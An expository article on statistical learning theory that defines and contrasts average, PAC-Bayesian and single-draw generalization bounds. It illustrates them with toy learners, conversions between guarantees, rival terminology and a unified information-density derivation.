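# Average, PAC-Bayesian and single-draw generalization bounds

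## Learners, losses and the generalization gap

A generalization bound is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much worse a learned predictor does on new data than on the data that trained it. Such bounds belong to statistical learning theory, a field that grew out of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis's work around 1970 and Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. People use them to certify a particular predictor, to design new learning algorithms, and to explain why existing ones work. Many learning algorithms make random choices, so a bound may concern an average over both the data and those choices, an average over the choices for the data at hand, or the single predictor the algorithm produced.

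### Training loss and population loss

A learning algorithm starts from a sample Z = (Z₁, …, Zₙ) of n examples. In supervised learning, an example is an input with its correct label, such as a day's barometric pressure and whether it rained that day. The usual assumption is that the examples are drawn independently from a single unknown distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the only unverifiable assumption behind the results he presents. It holds only roughly for weather, since neighbouring days resemble each other.

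A hypothesis w is a candidate predictor: a function from inputs to labels, or the list of parameters that fixes one. A loss ℓ(w, z) ≥ 0 scores hypothesis w on example z. In classification the common choice is the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Three quantities follow, where Z′ stands for a fresh example from the same distribution:

- training loss: L_Z(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w, Zᵢ)
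- population loss: L(w) = E[ℓ(w, Z′)]
- generalization gap: gen(w, Z) = L(w) − L_Z(w)

The training loss is also called the empirical risk, and the population loss is also called the true risk. "Generalization error" is ambiguous, because some authors use it for the gap between the two losses and others use it for the population loss.

Langford's running example is a forecaster that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 of 100 days. If it rains on half of all days, the training loss is 0.38, the population loss is 0.5 and the gap is 0.12. Someone who does not know the distribution can compute only the training loss, so the gap needs a bound.

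### Why selection biases the training loss

For a hypothesis fixed before the data arrive, the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the population loss: sometimes too high, sometimes too low, right on average. This stops being true once the sample has a hand in choosing the hypothesis. The simplest such rule, empirical risk minimization, picks whichever hypothesis has the lowest training loss. Jensen's inequality shows the direction of the bias:

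φ(E[X]) ≤ E[φ(X)] for every convex function φ, and the reverse for every concave one.

The minimum of several numbers is a concave function of those numbers, so

E[min_w L_Z(w)] ≤ min_w E[L_Z(w)] = min_w L(w).

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, use a chain of inequalities to compare the hypothesis selected by empirical risk minimization with the best one in the class. The selected hypothesis has an expected training loss no higher than the best hypothesis's population loss, and a population loss no lower than it. The expected generalization gap of empirical risk minimization is therefore never negative.

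The generalization gap can be large. Suppose each example records a day's weather and one toss of each of 1,000 fair coins, and hypothesis j forecasts rain whenever coin j lands heads. Every hypothesis has population loss 0.5. Over 100 days, a hypothesis chosen in advance makes 38 errors or fewer only about 1% of the time, so such a record would be decent evidence of skill. But the best of the 1,000 hypotheses makes about 34 errors on average despite having no skill, so its expected gap is roughly 0.16.

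Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, treat it as a general problem of reporting whichever result looked most interesting. They show that the largest of m noisy estimates, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, has a bias of at most σ√(2 log m), and that this bound becomes nearly exact as m grows if the estimates are independent. All logarithms here are natural. With σ = 0.05 and m = 1,000, as in the coin example, the bound is 0.19.

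### What a fresh test set buys

A test set of m new examples removes the bias because the hypothesis w is chosen before they are drawn. The average loss of w on these examples, L_T(w), is therefore again an unbiased estimate of L(w).

How far off can that estimate be? The answer takes two tools that recur in nearly every proof in the subject. One is a condition on the loss, which is σ-sub-Gaussian if, for every hypothesis w and every real number λ,

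E[exp(λ(L(w) − ℓ(w, Z′)))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2).

In words, the loss fluctuates around its mean no more wildly than a Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ. Any loss with values in [a, b] satisfies the condition with σ = (b − a)/2, so a loss in [0, 1] has σ = 1/2. Averaging m independent examples shrinks the parameter to σ/√m. The other tool is Markov's inequality:

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a for every nonnegative X and every a > 0.

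Applying Markov's inequality to exp(λ(L(w) − L_T(w))) with λ > 0, and then the sub-Gaussian condition, bounds the probability that L(w) exceeds L_T(w) by t or more. The bound is exp(λ²σ²/(2m) − λt), and it is smallest at λ = mt/σ², where it equals exp(−mt²/(2σ²)). For a loss in [0, 1], setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the test-set bound: with probability at least 1 − δ over the test set,

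L(w) ≤ L_T(w) + √(log(1/δ)/(2m)).

The confidence parameter δ is the probability with which the bound may fail. A two-sided version replaces 1/δ with 2/δ. For 38 errors on 100 test examples and δ = 0.1, Langford computes an interval from 0.26 to 0.50. Using the binomial distribution directly narrows the interval to 0.30–0.47.

The bound requires only that the learner commit to its hypothesis without knowledge of the test examples. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (Guan, Farokhi and Zhu, 2025) gives as the main reason to look for alternatives that examples held back for testing cannot improve the hypothesis, which hurts when data is scarce. In practice, people routinely violate the requirement by reusing the same test set. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) discusses the concern that researchers overfit to benchmarks over the years.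 The damage may be smaller than the theory allows. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public leaderboards, which contestants could consult repeatedly, with final rankings on untouched data in over one hundred Kaggle competitions, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

### Covering every hypothesis at once

The alternative is to let the same sample train the hypothesis and vouch for it, and to pay for the selection inside the bound. The classical way is to ask for a guarantee that holds for all hypotheses simultaneously, since it then holds for whichever one the learner picks. With M hypotheses, one can allow each a failure probability of δ/M and add up the failures. As Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, shows, this gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every w in the class,

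L(w) ≤ L_Z(w) + √(log(M/δ)/(2n)).

This bound differs from the test-set bound only in the extra log M, which accounts for using the data to choose the best hypothesis. In the coin example with δ = 0.1, the square root is 0.21, compared with 0.11 for a test set of the same size. Adding 0.21 to the training loss of 0.34 gives a bound of 0.55, which is above the true loss of 0.5.

Most classes of interest are infinite, and log M is then useless. For binary classification its replacement is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d: the largest number of inputs for which some hypothesis in the class produces each of the possible labellings. Take the rules "rain if the pressure is below c", one for each value of c. They can give a single day either label, but no value of c labels the lower of two pressures "dry" and the higher one "rain", so d = 1. If d is finite, then with probability at least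 1 − δ over the sample, for every w in the class and for any data distribution,

|L(w) − L_Z(w)| ≤ √(C(d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a universal constant. This property is uniform convergence. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds*, the standard monograph on the more recent bounds, note that the number of examples it requires has a matching lower bound, up to the constant. For a guarantee this broad, then, the dependence on d cannot improve.

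This breadth also makes the bound weak. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which learner produced w, so the bound is the same for a careful algorithm as for one that picks the hypothesis with the largest gap. Once d is comparable to n, the bound exceeds 1, the largest gap possible for a loss in [0, 1], and is vacuous. Hellström and Durisi (2020) observe in *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density* that such bounds tend to be crude for modern algorithms. A large neural network can represent hypotheses that generalize terribly, but the usual training methods seldom produce them on natural data. A bound that reflects this has to depend on the learner.

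### Learners that use randomness

For the newer bounds, a learner is a conditional distribution P(W|Z) over hypotheses. Given the sample Z, the output hypothesis W is drawn from this distribution. Information theorists would call this a noisy channel from data to hypotheses. A deterministic learner is the special case that puts all the probability on one hypothesis for each sample.

The gap gen(W, Z) is random because both the sample Z and the learner's choice of W given Z are random. Their joint distribution is P(W, Z) = P(Z)P(W|Z).

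Stochastic gradient descent, which trains most neural networks, is a learner of this kind. It repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters using small batches of examples, and a random seed determines the initial parameters, the order of the examples and any random changes to them. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measured how much such choices affect a standard image-quality score for one generative image model. Varying only the noise injected during training reproduced 77% of the full seed-to-seed standard deviation, varying only the initialization reproduced 67%, and varying only the data order reproduced 51%. With all three fixed, reruns differed only because of rounding on parallel hardware. For most purposes, a randomized learner with a fixed seed is therefore deterministic.

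Choosing among seeds is also subject to the winner's curse. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, changing only the seed. The networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the test set, and the best exceeded 95%. Jordan then split the test set in half. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02%. The networks had nearly the same population loss, so choosing a seed by test score mostly selected for noise. Seeds did produce real differences in quality among networks with very short training and among fine-tuning runs of the language model BERT-Large.

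### Measuring how much the hypothesis depends on the sample

If W did not depend on Z, the training loss would be an unbiased estimate of the population loss. The newer bounds grow with the learner's dependence on Z, which they measure by comparing two distributions over hypotheses. The posterior, P(W|Z), is the learner's distribution given the sample. The prior, Q, is the reference distribution, which in the basic setting is fixed before seeing the sample. The terms come from Bayesian statistics, but neither distribution needs to involve Bayes' rule.

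The usual yardstick is relative entropy, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = E_P[log(dP/dQ)],

where dP/dQ is the ratio of the two probabilities or densities and the expectation is over P. It is zero when P = Q, positive otherwise, and infinite if P gives positive probability to something that Q rules out. With a uniform prior on M hypotheses and a posterior that puts everything on one of them, D = log M, the same price as in the finite-class bound. A posterior that spreads its probability pays less.

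One particular reference distribution deserves its own notation: the marginal P(W), which is the posterior averaged over all the samples that might have arrived. Comparing with it yields the information density of a pair,

ı(W, Z) = log [dP(W, Z) / d(P(W)P(Z))],

the logarithm of how much likelier this hypothesis is given this sample than it is overall. Its expectation over the joint distribution is the mutual information I(W; Z), which equals the relative entropy of posterior from marginal, averaged over samples.

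The coin example shows how information density and mutual information differ. Suppose a learner always picks the best of the thousand hypotheses, breaking ties by a rule that uses the data and favours no coin. Each hypothesis then has overall probability 1/1,000, so the information density is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 for every pair that can occur, and the mutual information is also 6.9. Now suppose the learner first flips a separate fair coin and, on tails, picks a hypothesis uniformly at random instead. The information density is about 6.2 when the learner picks the best hypothesis and log(1/2) ≈ −0.7 when it picks any other. The mutual information is the average over draws, about 2.8, although no single draw has that information density.

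If the hypothesis W is a deterministic function of the sample, and W and the data are both continuous, the joint distribution of W and the sample has no density relative to the product of the marginals. The information density is then undefined, and the mutual information is infinite.

The marginal is also hard to use in practice because computing it requires the data distribution, which is unknown. One can instead use a prior Q that can be written down explicitly. Averaged over samples, the relative entropy of the posterior from Q is I(W; Z) + D(P(W)‖Q), as Xu and Raginsky note. On average, then, no prior gives a smaller relative entropy than the marginal, and any other prior increases it by D(P(W)‖Q).

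## Three notions of generalization error, defined and told apart

The generalization gap depends on both the training sample and the learner's random choices. An average bound averages over both, a PAC-Bayesian bound over the random choices alone, and a single-draw bound over neither. For some learners, a bound of zero holds under one of these notions while no bound below 1 holds under another.

### What each bound averages and what it leaves random

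Take a number ε ≥ 0 and a confidence parameter δ between 0 and 1.

- average bound: E[gen(W, Z)] ≤ ε
- PAC-Bayesian bound: with probability at least 1 − δ over Z, E[gen(W, Z) | Z] ≤ ε
- single-draw bound: with probability at least 1 − δ over the pair (W, Z), gen(W, Z) ≤ ε

The average bound takes the expectation over the joint distribution of sample and hypothesis. The resulting number depends only on the learner, the data distribution and n, so nothing random remains and no δ is needed. The PAC-Bayesian bound takes the expectation over the posterior P(W|Z) only. The posterior-averaged gap still varies with the sample, and δ limits the probability of drawing a sample on which it exceeds ε. The single-draw bound takes no expectation. It applies to the one hypothesis that training produced, and δ limits the probability of drawing a sample and hypothesis whose gap exceeds ε.

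An average bound limits a learning method's generalization gap, averaged over all the datasets that might have been drawn. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) point out that nobody needs such a bound to estimate a loss, because evaluating the hypothesis on one fresh example already gives an unbiased estimate. They want average bounds to help them understand why training loss and population loss differ. A practitioner, however, usually has a single training set, and Hellström and colleagues consider a guarantee that holds with high probability over the draw of the data more relevant in that situation.

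The PAC-Bayesian bound applies to the Gibbs classifier, a predictor that draws a new hypothesis from the posterior each time it is used. Given the sample, its chance of error on a new example is E[L(W) | Z]. Hellström and Durisi see an advantage in working with a whole distribution, which can express uncertainty about the hypotheses and exploit correlations between them. But people rarely want to deploy a Gibbs classifier. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, give the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient should receive one reproducible answer. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, go further and call classical PAC-Bayes unusable in many practical situations for this reason. The single-draw bound is the matching guarantee for one model that someone trains, keeps and deploys.

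In most theorems, ε is a formula rather than a constant. A probabilistic bound is data-dependent if its value changes with the observed sample, and data-independent otherwise. One can evaluate a data-independent bound before collecting data, for instance to find how many examples would keep the gap below 0.05 with 95% confidence. This number is called the sample complexity. Data-dependent bounds require the sample but are often tighter, as Hellström and Durisi note. In a single-draw bound, ε may also depend on the hypothesis, so two runs on the same sample can have different bounds.

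The theorems also differ in what the user can choose after seeing the data. Most PAC-Bayesian theorems guarantee that, with high probability over the sample, the inequality holds simultaneously for every posterior distribution over hypotheses, so the user can try several and keep the one with the best bound. A single-draw theorem cannot offer this choice, because its probability is taken over W as well, and W has no distribution until the learner is specified. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) therefore considers only the posterior that one fixed algorithm produces from the sample.

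Finally, the probability 1 − δ is over the random draw of the sample, so a PAC-Bayesian bound with δ = 0.05 holds for at least 95% of draws. This does not mean that the bound has a 95% chance of holding for a sample already drawn. For some learners, inspecting that sample is enough to show that the bound has failed.

### Three learners that separate the notions

Let the domain be the integers from 1 to N = 10⁶. Each example is a point drawn uniformly at random and labeled 0. The sample has n = 100 examples, and we use the 0-1 loss.

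The always-0 hypothesis makes no errors, so its gap is 0. The memorizer predicts 0 on the points in the sample and 1 everywhere else. Its training loss is 0 and its population loss is 1 − K/N, where K is the number of distinct points in the sample. Since K is at most 100, its gap is at least 0.9999.

Learner A adds up the indices of its 100 sample points. If the sum is a multiple of 100, it outputs the memorizer, and otherwise the always-0 hypothesis. Because N is a multiple of 100, all remainders are equally likely, so A outputs the memorizer on exactly 1% of samples. Learner B ignores the indices and, on every sample, outputs the memorizer with probability 0.01 and the always-0 hypothesis with probability 0.99. Learner C outputs the memorizer with probability 0.5 and otherwise its opposite, the hypothesis that predicts 1 on the sample points and 0 elsewhere.

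The true gaps, to two decimals, are as follows.

| Learner | Average gap | Posterior-averaged gap | Gap of the drawn hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 1 on 1% of samples, 0 on the rest | 1 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 on every sample | 1 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 on every sample | 1 or −1, each with probability 0.5 |

Suppose 1,000 teams each gather their own sample and train once. With either A or B, about ten teams get a predictor that is wrong on nearly every new input, and they can't tell from their training loss, which is 0 for every team. The learners differ when one of these teams retrains on the same data. Learner A always returns the memorizer again, while learner B returns the always-0 hypothesis with probability 0.99. If the teams instead redraw the hypothesis for every prediction, B gives every team a predictor that errs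 about once in a hundred uses, while A still gives about ten teams a useless predictor and the rest a perfect one.

Which learner has the better PAC-Bayesian guarantee depends on δ. At δ = 0.05, the smallest valid ε is 0 for A and 0.01 for B. At δ = 0.005 it is 1 for A, whose bad samples are now too common to ignore, and still 0.01 for B. The smallest valid single-draw ε is the same for both learners: 0 at δ = 0.05 and 1 at δ = 0.005. (These are the best values that any bound could achieve, and the standard formulas may give larger ones.)

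To see where the difference comes from, write G for the random number gen(W, Z). The average gap is the mean of G. A single-draw guarantee with constant ε is a statement about the upper tail of G. Both depend only on the distribution of G, which is the same for A and B apart from differences in the fourth decimal place. The posterior-averaged gap is E[G | Z], and to compute it one must also know how much of the variation in G comes from the sample and how much from the learner. The law of total variance makes the split explicit:

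Var(G) = Var(E[G | Z]) + E[Var(G | Z)].

The total variance of G is about 0.0099 for both learners. All of A's variance comes from Var(E[G | Z]), because the sample determines the outcome, while almost all of B's comes from E[Var(G | Z)], because the coin determines the outcome.

The difference between A and B can depend on a programming detail. If B took its seed from a checksum of the data instead of a random number generator, it would be much like A. Single runs on fresh samples would produce the memorizer as often as before, but the PAC-Bayesian guarantee at δ = 0.005 would rise from 0.01 to 1.

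### When gaps cancel

Learner C shows a different problem, which is that large gaps can cancel when averaged. The opposite hypothesis has training loss 1 and population loss K/N, so its gap is K/N − 1, the negative of the memorizer's gap. C's average gap is therefore 0, and its posterior-averaged gap is also 0 on every sample, but every hypothesis it outputs has a gap of at least 0.9999 in absolute value. Someone who relied on those zeros and used the training loss to estimate the population loss would be wrong by nearly the full range of the loss on every run.

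Many papers state their average bounds for |E[gen(W, Z)]|, where positive and negative values of gen(W, Z) can still cancel. To prevent this, the absolute value has to go inside the expectation. For learner C, E|gen(W, Z)| is about 1.

*Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2022) constructs a subtler learner with an average gap of zero. Its examples are binary strings, and a hypothesis is a way of dividing all possible strings into groups of size n. Unless the sample contains duplicates, the learner picks a random division in which the sample is one of the groups. The loss on a string is 1 if the strings in its group contain an odd number of ones in total, and 0 otherwise. The training examples are all in one group, so they have the same loss, and the training loss is 0 or 1. About half of all groups contain an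 odd number of ones, so the population loss is near 1/2. The average gap is 0 by symmetry, but with probability at least 1/2 the training and population losses differ by at least 1/4.

In this construction the sample determines the sign of the gap, whereas in learner C a coin flip does. The gap therefore does not cancel when averaged over the posterior, and the average is close to 1/2 in absolute value on nearly every sample. A PAC-Bayesian analysis would reveal this learner's large gap but not C's.

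Harutyunyan and colleagues observe that the training loss rarely exceeds the population loss in practice. If it never does, the gap is never negative, so E[gen(W, Z)] and E|gen(W, Z)| are equal. This holds for every learner that fits its sample perfectly, since a training loss of 0 makes the gap equal to the population loss. Such learners include A and B, as well as many large neural networks when the loss is classification error. For a learner that leaves some training error, positive and negative gaps can still cancel in principle, though hardly as much as for learner C.

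### Getting from one guarantee to another

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues order the three notions by specificity, with average bounds as the least specific and single-draw bounds as the most. They say the more specific guarantees carry more practical information but are often harder to calculate or control. In *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024) describe bounds in expectation as weaker than PAC-Bayesian bounds, and single-draw bounds as stronger. Harutyunyan and colleagues rank average bounds as the easiest to obtain and single-draw bounds as the hardest.

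A single-draw bound does not imply the PAC-Bayesian bound with the same ε and δ, even though it is called "stronger". Learner B, for example, satisfies a single-draw bound with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, but its posterior-averaged gap is positive on every sample, so it satisfies no PAC-Bayesian bound with ε = 0 at any δ below 1. One can still convert between the notions, with some loss in the guarantee.

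Let the loss take values in [0, 1], so that the gap lies between −1 and 1. Then for every sample and hypothesis,

|gen(W, Z)| ≤ ε + 1{|gen(W, Z)| > ε},

where the last term is 1 if the gap exceeds ε in size and 0 if it does not. Suppose a single-draw bound (ε, δ) holds for the absolute gap, which means that the last term equals 1 with probability at most δ. Taking expectations over sample and hypothesis gives

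|E[gen(W, Z)]| ≤ E|gen(W, Z)| ≤ ε + δ.

For A and B, with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, this gives 0.01, and the true average is 0.009999 or slightly more.

To get a PAC-Bayesian statement, take the expectation over the posterior alone. Let q(Z) be the probability, given the sample, that the drawn hypothesis has a gap larger than ε in size. The inequality becomes

E[|gen(W, Z)| | Z] ≤ ε + q(Z).

The average of q(Z) over samples is at most δ. By Markov's inequality, the probability that q(Z) is at least √δ is at most √δ. So with probability at least 1 − √δ over the sample, the posterior-averaged gap is at most ε + √δ.

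The square root makes the converted guarantee much weaker. A single-draw bound with ε = 0 and 99% confidence becomes a PAC-Bayesian bound of 0.1 with 90% confidence. A better proof technique would not help, as a learner between A and B shows. This learner outputs the memorizer with probability 0.1 whenever the sum of the indices is a multiple of 10, and the always-0 hypothesis in all other cases. Its gap has the same distribution as the gaps of A and B, and its posterior-averaged gap is 0.1 on a tenth of all samples. One can only trade accuracy against confidence, by choosing any s > 0. The posterior-averaged gap is then at most ε + s on all but a fraction δ/s of samples.

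By the same reasoning, a PAC-Bayesian bound (ε, δ) implies an average bound of ε + δ. If ε depends on the sample or the hypothesis, the average bound uses its expectation instead. The extra δ rarely matters when the bound is available at every confidence level, because one can set δ = 1/n, provided that ε grows slowly as δ shrinks.

In the opposite direction, from averages to probabilities, Markov's inequality is the basic tool. It requires a nonnegative quantity, so one has to start from the absolute gap. If E|gen(W, Z)| ≤ a, then

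P(|gen(W, Z)| ≥ a/δ) ≤ δ,

which is a single-draw bound with ε = a/δ. Applying Markov's inequality to E[|gen(W, Z)| | Z] instead gives a PAC-Bayesian bound with the same ε. The factor 1/δ is steep. An average of 0.01 becomes a bound of 0.2 at δ = 0.05 and a vacuous one at δ = 0.01. For single draws, A and B show that nothing better is possible without further information, since at any δ below 0.01 the true answer for them is about 1.

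A PAC-Bayesian bound (ε, δ) on the posterior average of the absolute gap converts to a single-draw bound in the same way. On each sample where the bound holds, Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction δ′ of the posterior has a gap of ε/δ′ or more. A hypothesis drawn from the posterior therefore has a gap below ε/δ′ with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. For learner B, the bound holds with ε = 0.01 on every sample, so setting δ′ = 0.05 gives a gap below 0.2 with probability at least 0.95.

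None of these steps can start from a signed average. Learner C, for example, has an average gap of 0 but the worst possible tail. If a learner has zero training loss, its gap is never negative, so an ordinary average bound is enough.

Another way out is to bound the expected square of the gap. Harutyunyan and colleagues cite several results of the form E[gen(W, Z)²] ≤ (I(W; Z) + c)/n for some constant c. Markov's inequality, applied to the square, then gives

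|gen(W, Z)| ≤ √((I(W; Z) + c)/(nδ))

with probability at least 1 − δ, so the price falls from 1/δ to 1/√δ. This is still a power of 1/δ, and a high-probability bound may grow only logarithmically in it.

Uniform convergence, the classical guarantee for all hypotheses at once, does not fit exactly into any of the three notions, as Hellström and colleagues remark, but it implies both PAC-Bayesian and single-draw bounds with the same ε and δ. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample Z, |gen(w, Z)| ≤ ε for every w in the class. On any sample where this holds, the same inequality holds for any average over the class and for any hypothesis the learner might draw from it.

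### Deterministic learners

If the learner is deterministic, the sample fixes the hypothesis. Write w(Z) for it. The posterior puts all its probability on w(Z), so

E[gen(W, Z) | Z] = gen(w(Z), Z),

and averaging over the posterior changes nothing. Drawing the pair (W, Z) is also the same as drawing Z alone. The PAC-Bayesian bound and the single-draw bound are then the same statement with the same ε and δ. Learner A is deterministic, which is why its row in the table lists the same distribution twice. The average gap remains a separate notion, since one number cannot show that A fails completely on 1% of samples.

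Some bounds are unusable even though the two notions coincide. On a continuous space of hypotheses, a prior with a density gives any single hypothesis probability zero. A deterministic learner's posterior puts all its probability on one hypothesis, so its relative entropy from that prior is infinite, and a PAC-Bayesian bound built on it is vacuous. People who want such a bound for a neural network therefore usually add noise to the trained parameters and bound the error of the noisy network, as *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) describes.

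Fixing a random seed also makes a learner deterministic, but it changes which learner the guarantee applies to. Suppose learner B draws a seed from 1 to 100 and outputs the memorizer on seed 7. On every sample, the gap is about 1 with seed 7 and 0 with any other seed. The single-draw guarantee for B fails with probability 0.01 over the draw of both the seed and the sample, so it does not cover a seed that somebody picked for other reasons, such as a good score on a leaderboard.

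### Rival names

Authors sometimes use the same word for different things. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson in 1997 and David McAllester in 1998 began the PAC-Bayesian line of work, and McAllester named it. Without a qualifier, "PAC-Bayesian bound" nearly always means a bound on the posterior average that holds with a stated probability over the sample.

With a qualifier, "PAC-Bayesian" can describe a bound that holds only on average, so a paper with "PAC-Bayes" in its title may not prove a bound with a confidence parameter δ. According to Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, PAC-Bayesian researchers had derived average bounds by 2006, a decade before information theorists made them popular, and some of the names reflect that origin. *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds* (2024) has a "PAC-Bayes bound in expectation", which it credits to Pierre Alquier and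 James Ridgway. Arnak Dalalyan and Joseph Salmon wrote of bounds of "PAC-Bayesian type". Grünwald and colleagues introduced "MAC-Bayesian", for "mean approximately correct", to distinguish the average version of their result from the probabilistic one, and some authors prefer "expectedly approximately correct", or EAC.

Single-draw bounds go back to two works of 2007, one by Olivier Catoni and one by Gilles Blanchard and François Fleuret. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues credit the name "single-draw" to Hellström and Durisi, who say they took it from Catoni. Information theorists tend to use "single-draw", while Catoni, Alquier, Gérard Biau and Benjamin Guedj have used "pointwise" or "derandomized". The usual term in recent machine-learning papers is "disintegrated", as in Bastian and colleagues and in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*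 (2024). It refers to taking apart the integral over the posterior, which leaves a separate statement for each hypothesis.

"Derandomized" is the most treacherous of these terms. Besides a single draw, it can refer to the following:

- The mean hypothesis. Pradeep Banerjee and Guido Montúfar use the term for bounds on gen(E[W | Z], Z), the gap of the hypothesis one gets by averaging the parameters. If the loss is convex in the parameters, Jensen's inequality ensures that the population loss of the mean hypothesis is no larger than the posterior average. For neural networks there is no such assurance.
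- A majority vote. Leblanc and Germain apply their derandomization framework to the predictor that outputs whichever label has the most posterior weight behind it. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the weight is wrong, so the vote's population loss is at most twice the posterior average. It can also be far smaller. For learner B, the majority vote is the always-0 hypothesis, which never errs, while the posterior average is 0.01.
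- Any deterministic algorithm. *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (2019) uses "derandomized PAC-Bayesian bounds" for learning bounds on deterministic algorithms that one derives with PAC-Bayesian tools.

"Disintegrated" has a second use. Hellström and Durisi report that Jeffrey Negrea and colleagues call D(P(W|Z)‖P(W)), whose average over samples is I(W; Z), the "disintegrated mutual information". Negrea and colleagues use it in average bounds, so there the word describes the information measure and not the guarantee.

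## Deriving all three bounds from one inequality

Average, PAC-Bayesian and single-draw bounds can all come from one inequality about the joint distribution of the sample and the hypothesis. Hellström and Durisi proved the version below in 2020, drawing on an argument that Catoni used in 2007 for losses equal to 0 or 1. The three bounds differ only in how much one averages before applying Markov's inequality. The proof contains a free parameter, λ. One may optimize λ in the average bound, but in the other two one may not optimize it after seeing the data. Hellström and Durisi at first missed this distinction and later published a correction.

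### From independent pairs to trained pairs

The method is based on exponential stochastic inequalities, which are statements of the form E[exp(X)] ≤ 1, where X is a random variable. Hellström and colleagues trace their use in generalization bounds to Catoni and to work by Tong Zhang in 2006. Jensen's inequality gives exp(E[X]) ≤ E[exp(X)] ≤ 1, so the mean of X is at most 0. Markov's inequality gives P(exp(X) > 1/δ) ≤ δ, so X is at most log(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For a generalization bound, X should be the gap minus some measure of how much the hypothesis depends on the sample.

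Start with a hypothesis w chosen before the sample arrives. If the loss is σ-sub-Gaussian, the average of n independent losses is σ/√n-sub-Gaussian, so for every real number λ

E[exp(λ gen(w, Z))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/(2n)).

Dividing by the right-hand side gives an exponential stochastic inequality for this one hypothesis:

E[exp(λ gen(w, Z) − λ²σ²/(2n))] ≤ 1.

Now replace w with a random hypothesis W′ that has the marginal distribution P(W) but is independent of Z. One could produce such a pair by training on one sample and then evaluating the gap on another. The inequality holds for every w, so it also holds on average over W′:

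E[exp(λ gen(W′, Z) − λ²σ²/(2n))] ≤ 1.

The pair of interest, however, is (W, Z), where the learner trained W on Z itself. A change of measure connects the two cases. It rewrites an expectation under one distribution as an expectation under another, weighting each outcome by the ratio of its two probabilities. Here the ratio of the independent probability to the true joint probability is exp(−ı(W, Z)), by the definition of the information density. The result is the inequality of Hellström and Durisi:

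E[exp(λ gen(W, Z) − λ²σ²/(2n) − ı(W, Z))] ≤ 1.

When the learner picks the best of 1,000 coins, each pair of data and hypothesis it produces is 1,000 times as likely as it would be if the hypothesis were chosen independently of the data, so each pair gets the weight 1/1,000. The information density in the exponent is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9.

The rewriting requires absolute continuity. In the original form of this condition, independent drawing must be able to produce every pair that the learner can. Otherwise the information density is undefined, as it is for a deterministic learner on continuous data. In their correction, Hellström and Durisi add the converse, that the learner must also be able to produce every pair that independent drawing can. This avoids technical problems with the change of measure.

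Learners A and B violate the converse. On 1% of runs they output a memorizer of the sample, and otherwise they output the always-0 hypothesis. Drawing the hypothesis and sample independently can pair a memorizer with a sample it did not memorize. Neither learner can produce such a pair, so its information density is −∞. The inequality still holds, because an exponential is never negative and leaving these pairs out of the expectation cannot increase it. Alquier leaves them out in his proof of a single-draw bound. The stronger condition makes the change of measure an exact equality, but an upper bound needs only the original condition.

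### Where to average and where to apply Markov's inequality

For the average bound, apply Jensen's inequality over both sample and hypothesis. The information density turns into its mean, the mutual information, and for λ > 0

E[gen(W, Z)] ≤ λσ²/(2n) + I(W; Z)/λ.

The first term grows with λ and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest at λ = √(2n I(W; Z))/σ. A negative λ of the same size limits the gap from below, so

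|E[gen(W, Z)]| ≤ √(2σ² I(W; Z)/n).

Xu and Raginsky had already proved this bound in 2017. It can be quite close to the true average gap. For the best of 1,000 coins over 100 days, σ = 1/2 and I(W; Z) = 6.9, so the bound is 0.19, while the true gap is about 0.16.

For the PAC-Bayesian bound, apply Jensen's inequality only over the hypothesis, with the sample held fixed. The gap turns into its posterior average, and the information density turns into the relative entropy D(P(W|Z)‖P(W)). What remains is random only through Z. Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

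E[gen(W, Z) | Z] ≤ λσ²/(2n) + [D(P(W|Z)‖P(W)) + log(1/δ)]/λ.

This derivation fixes the learner in advance, although a variant of it covers all posteriors at once.

For the single-draw bound, skip Jensen's inequality and apply Markov's inequality directly. With probability at least 1 − δ over the pair (W, Z),

gen(W, Z) ≤ λσ²/(2n) + [ı(W, Z) + log(1/δ)]/λ.

The information term is always averaged over the same random variables as the generalization gap. Average bounds therefore contain mutual information, PAC-Bayesian bounds contain relative entropy, and single-draw bounds contain information density. The PAC-Bayesian and single-draw bounds also contain a log(1/δ) term, because they hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the remaining randomness.

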